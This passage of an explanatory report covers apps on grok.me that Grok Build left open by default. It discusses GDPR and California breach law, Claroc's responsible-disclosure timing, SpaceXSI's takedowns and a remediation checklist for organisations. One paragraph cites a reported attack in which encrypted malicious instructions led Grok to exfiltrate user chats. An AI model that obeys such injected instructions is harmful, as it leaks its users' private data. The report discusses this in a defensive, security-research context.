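Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to protect data by default. In particular, personal data must not become accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without "the individual's intervention". Januschewsky says the principle requires the most privacy-friendly setting from the start. Article 25(2) is less strict, because a default of either "Only you" or "Invited users" could satisfy it.

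Strangers can find the addresses, so "Anyone with the link" probably means access by "an indefinite number" of people. It is harder to determine who the "individual" is and whether SpaceXSI is a controller.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, takes "individual" to mean the person whose data it is. On that reading, when Nadia, the fictional office manager, published her drivers' phone numbers, her clicks did not count as intervention by the drivers, who had no chance to intervene. SpaceXSI could argue that the creator intervenes by clicking Publish and confirming the access setting, which would be persuasive if creators published only their own data.

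They may not help the regulator's case against SpaceXSI either, because Article 25(2) binds only controllers. SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) covers personal data the company processes for enterprise customers. This makes the customer the controller and SpaceXSI a "processor", which acts on the customer's instructions. If Nadia's firm had an enterprise account, the firm would be responsible for choosing a safer setting. The GDPR's introduction says only that software makers should be "encouraged" to consider data protection in their designs.

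The argument that SpaceXSI is a controller too is stronger for consumer accounts. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held that Russmedia, a Romanian company that ran a classified advertising website, was a controller of a woman's personal data in an advertisement posted by a user. The advertisement falsely presented her as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. One reason for the ruling was that Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, copy and distribute users' content for its own commercial purposes.

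SpaceXSI's consumer terms go at least as far as Russmedia's, giving the company a perpetual right to use, publish and distribute what users enter "for any purpose", though separate terms apply in Europe and may narrow that right. SpaceXSI also chose the default and the address system that made the apps discoverable. But it could argue that it hosts apps for their creators, whereas Russmedia organised advertisements into its own marketplace.

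Regulators have enforced Article 25(2) against a platform's default before. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly because children's accounts were public unless the child changed the setting. But TikTok was plainly a controller, and the children were publishing their own data.

SpaceXSI would have a weak legal argument if it pointed out that most of the open apps are harmless, because the GDPR does not excuse a default that exposes personal data in some apps just because other apps contain none. Its better defence is that it is only a processor. That defence is fairly strong for enterprise accounts but much weaker for consumer accounts since the Russmedia judgment. If a regulator found a breach of Article 25, the maximum fine would be €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

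### Passwords and staff lists in California

Every US state has its own breach law, and most are narrower than the GDPR. California's law (Civil Code section 1798.82) applies when an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted data about a resident, or when the business reasonably believes this has happened. If the exposed records belonged to Californians, the way the law applied would vary greatly from record to record.

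| Exposed data | Would the statute require notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timesheet usernames and passwords | Probably | Together they give access to an online account |
| Hospital employees' names and job titles | No | The law does not list job titles |
| Job applicants' names and email addresses | No | An email address counts only with a password or security answer |
| Service technicians' names, efficiency and bonuses | No | The law does not list pay or performance |
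| Named workers' medical exams | Probably | A name with medical information counts |

The word "acquired" makes the statute harder to apply to the other open apps than to the timesheet. Someone who glances at a page has seen the data but may not have acquired it. With the timesheet, each visitor's browser downloaded the script containing the passwords, so the contractor would struggle to argue that Claroc had not acquired them. The contractor could argue that the passwords no longer worked and so would not have given access to anything.

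Since 1 January 2026, California has required businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a data breach. The law previously set no fixed deadline. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. Licensed hospitals must separately report unauthorised access to patient records to the state's health department within 15 business days, so they cannot rely on HIPAA's 60 days.

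California also lets residents sue some larger businesses whose poor security exposed their passwords or medical information. Each resident can recover about $100 to $800 without proving a loss. That would total less than $15,000 for 18 workers and could reach $3 million for 3,784 people.

### Regulators and courts so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a regulatory investigation, lawsuit or breach notice over the open apps. Januschewsky mentions an inquiry into X that Ireland's regulator opened in February 2026, but it began five months before Grok Build's beta, so it cannot have been about these apps.

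The lack of public breach notices is weak evidence that no organisation has a duty to notify, because several deadlines have not passed. An organisation that learned of the problem on 10 November would have until 10 December under California's general rule, and until 9 January under HIPAA, to notify the people affected. It would have until 1 March 2027 to report a breach affecting fewer than 500 patients to HHS. European organisations may already have notified their regulators, which do not normally publish such notices.

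HIPAA leaves enforcement to HHS and state attorneys general, so a patient could not sue under it, but might be able to sue the hospital or SpaceXSI under state privacy or negligence law. SpaceXSI's consumer terms send most disputes to Texas courts and include a class-action waiver. The patient in the briefing probably never accepted those terms, so SpaceXSI would have difficulty enforcing them against that patient.

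## The report to SpaceXSI, the takedowns and what stayed online

Claroc first reported the open apps to SpaceXSI on Sunday, 8 November 2026. According to Cornelißen, it wrote to the address in SpaceXSI's security.txt, a file that lists where to report security problems. On Monday Claroc reported 22 more staff apps, so the first message had presumably covered the other two. It published its findings on Tuesday.

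When SpaceXSI didn't reply, someone at Claroc tagged Elon Musk and a Grok manager on X, according to Januschewsky, who gives no date. SpaceXSI still did not answer Claroc before publication. It gave its statement on the defaults to a journalist. The press accounts don't say when, but the statement was public by 12 November.

SpaceXSI had only one full working day to reply before Claroc published, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of indifference. The Hacker News also reported on 11 November that all 24 staff apps were offline, so someone at SpaceXSI had acted after reading either Claroc's messages or the news.

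Grok's maker had responded in a similar way in 2025, when it was still called xAI. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans published code for passwords and keys, had found a working key to unreleased Grok models. GitGuardian alerted an xAI employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security team, which told it to use a different reporting channel. A few hours later, the page containing the key was gone.

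### What SpaceXSI took down

Subtracting the staff apps from Claroc's count leaves 35,554 open apps. Claroc said SpaceXSI had not taken these down. Januschewsky, citing the news site The Decoder, adds that the company did not promise to contact their creators. On 12 November, Popular AI could not confirm that SpaceXSI had changed the default for everyone or that the other exposed apps were secure. 凤凰网 wrote the same day that the company had not said what would happen to those apps. These accounts cover only the first two days after publication.

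Januschewsky compares SpaceXSI to someone who cleans out their own cellar and leaves the neighbours to fend for themselves. The company has a reasonable defence, because it can order its own employees to take an app down, but a customer's app belongs to the customer. xAI's August launch announcement had also told creators "you decide who can open it". If about nine in ten open apps were harmless, closing them all would have broken roughly 32,000 games, calculators and landing pages.

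SpaceXSI could have asked every creator of an open app whether they wanted strangers to see it. Nobody would have had to judge what the apps contained, and the company presumably has an email address or X account for most creators. It could also have closed the apps with the most serious exposures while it waited for answers. It could have taken both steps without suspending sharing for everyone, which is what Meta did with Muse.

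It isn't clear from the accounts whether Claroc gave SpaceXSI a list of the serious apps that belonged to other users. Without one, the company would have had to find them itself, though hosting them all would have helped.

### Whether two days was enough

Two days is very short notice in security research. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives 45 days, and Claroc had given Meta ten.

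These periods give a company time to write and test a fix, because publishing a flaw before then mostly helps attackers. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker get a user's chats from Grok. Researchers told xAI about it in June, and the attack still worked when the article appeared on 20 August. Publishing in June would have given Grok's users little protection, because they could not fix the flaw themselves.

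An open app is different because its creator can close it in a minute, without SpaceXSI writing any code. Nadia, the fictional office manager with the removals planner, only needs to find out that strangers can open the planner, and she could learn that from a news story.

Strangers can also learn from the same story that grok.me is worth searching. They may have suspected it already, since Claroc had described the method in its Muse report three weeks earlier, but the story still helps them by naming a specific place to look.

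An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 700 open apps hold serious material, and each has a 0.1% chance a day of being found by a stranger. For two weeks after publication the chance rises to 1% a day. Half the creators close their apps on the day of publication, and the others do nothing. Over 104 days, strangers would find this many apps:

| Claroc's choice | What SpaceXSI does | Apps found by strangers |
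|---|---|---|
| Publish after two days | Nothing | 73 |
| Publish after 90 days | Nothing | 102 |
| Publish after 90 days | Closes nine in ten of the apps after a week | 15 |

Waiting is therefore by far the best choice if the company uses the time, and the worst if it doesn't. The benefit of publishing early also depends on how many creators hear the news. If only one in ten closed their app, strangers would find 130 apps after early publication and 136 after a long wait. Nadia does not read security news, so the lower response may be more realistic.

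SpaceXSI removed the staff apps in November 2026, within about three days of the first message, although Claroc had some reason to doubt that it would act. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who had spent weeks answering xAI's questions about several weaknesses in Grok. xAI closed every report as "Informational", a label for reports that it does not intend to treat as security flaws, and the researcher published them in December 2024 to warn users.

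Waiting another week to publish would probably have been worth the risk. In the example, the delay would have let strangers find two or three more apps, but it would also have given SpaceXSI time to contact creators. The risk would have been greater if criminals were already searching grok.me, which Claroc could not rule out. Claroc also had a commercial reason to hurry, because another company could have published the same discovery first.

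Claroc's treatment of the 30 organisations is harder to defend. According to Cornelißen, it began writing to them on 10 November, the day it published. It could have written privately to the hospital group a week earlier, and the group might have closed its staff list before Claroc published. Perhaps Claroc was still working out whose data it had found, or hoped that SpaceXSI would close everything at once. It did withhold the organisations' names, which made their apps harder to pick out from the rest.

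Claroc could also have published in two stages. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details. A similar notice could have told creators to check their access settings before Claroc explained how to find the apps. Some strangers would have guessed the method from the Muse report, but creators would have had time to check their settings before the others learned it.

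### How Claroc handled other people's apps

Claroc says it loaded each first page once, used none of the passwords it found and changed data only in its own test apps. *L'agent de codage Grok Build divulgue une multitude d'informations confidentielles*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, describes the method as passive enumeration rather than a break-in. "Passive" fits the search for names better than the next step, in which Claroc sent requests to 43,551 addresses, though any visitor's browser could have made the same requests.

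There were practical reasons for the limits. If Claroc had tried one of the 18 timesheet passwords, it would have entered a worker's account without permission, which is a crime in many countries even when the password is in plain view. A test change to the fire department's shift board could have sent home someone who was supposed to be on duty.

Claroc loaded each page only once, and its reviewers sorted some of the apps by hand, so they presumably worked from saved copies. Claroc may still hold the intensive-care briefing, the staff list and the passwords. The press accounts don't say how it stores such copies or when it will delete them. An organisation that hears from Claroc should ask for written answers to both questions, along with the dates of Claroc's visits.

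All this is based on Claroc's own description of its work. SpaceXSI should be able to check part of it by using its server logs to see whether Claroc's computers requested more than the first pages.

### What closing an app does not undo

If Nadia changes her planner to "Invited users", she keeps new strangers out but doesn't remove existing copies. A visitor may have saved the page, and a search engine may have stored its text. The cover picture that Grok makes for link previews may also remain in chats where someone pasted the link, which matters if it shows part of a roster. If Nadia had allowed other people to copy and change the planner, a copy in someone else's account would presumably stay online at its own address despite her new setting.

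The 18 timesheet passwords may need to be replaced even if the exposed data is deleted, because someone may already have seen them. Axios made the same point in July about any passwords and keys in the code that SpaceXAI's terminal tool had uploaded, when the company promised to delete that code.

Closing an app is also safer than deleting it straight away. Deletion may remove the access log, the list of people who signed in and the only record of what the page contained, all of which the organisation may need to decide whom to warn.

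### Checks for creators and organisations

Nadia can secure her planner in a few minutes. She changes the setting, invites her eleven drivers and opens the address in a private browser window to check that it asks her to sign in. A hospital group with thousands of employees first has to find out which apps exist. The sequence below combines the four checks that Cornelißen reports from Claroc with Popular AI's advice to individual creators, and adds a few steps based on how the apps work.

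1. Ask staff which app builders they use. Each builder publishes under its own domain, so the organisation has to know the builders before it can search for the apps. People are more likely to answer if admitting to an app does not get them into trouble.

2. Look for the apps. Claroc recommends searching passive DNS for the builders' domains and opening the results in a private window. On grok.me, however, that search returns everyone's apps, and four random words do not reveal the owner. The organisation's own DNS logs are a better place to start, because they show which grok.me names its computers have looked up. They will miss an app that staff open only on their phones over a mobile network.

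3. Close every app that holds private data before testing it further, because it stays exposed during the tests. Take a screenshot of the old access setting and write down the time. The organisation may later have to show how long the app was open.

4. Open each app in a private window while signed out. The creator's usual browser is already signed in, so it may show the app whatever the setting. Popular AI advises checking the stored data as well as the page.

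5. Test the app's own sign-in with an outsider's account, preferably on a copy that contains made-up data. A colleague's account proves nothing, because colleagues are supposed to get in. If the outsider's account gets in, as it did with Claroc's customer list, correcting the code may not be enough. A stranger whom the app had already added to the team would pass the corrected check too, so the owner also has to remove unknown people from the list of members.

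6. Search the app's scripts for names, email addresses and passwords. As with the timesheet, they may be there without ever appearing on the screen.

7. Replace every password and key that was in an open app, and tell the people concerned to change it wherever else they used it. This should follow the repair, because new passwords in the same script would be just as exposed as the old ones.

8. Ask SpaceXSI for the access logs, and have someone who knows privacy law decide whether the organisation must notify anyone. This should start on the day the organisation discovers the exposure, in parallel with the technical work, because some legal deadlines are as short as 72 hours and SpaceXSI may not keep its logs for long.
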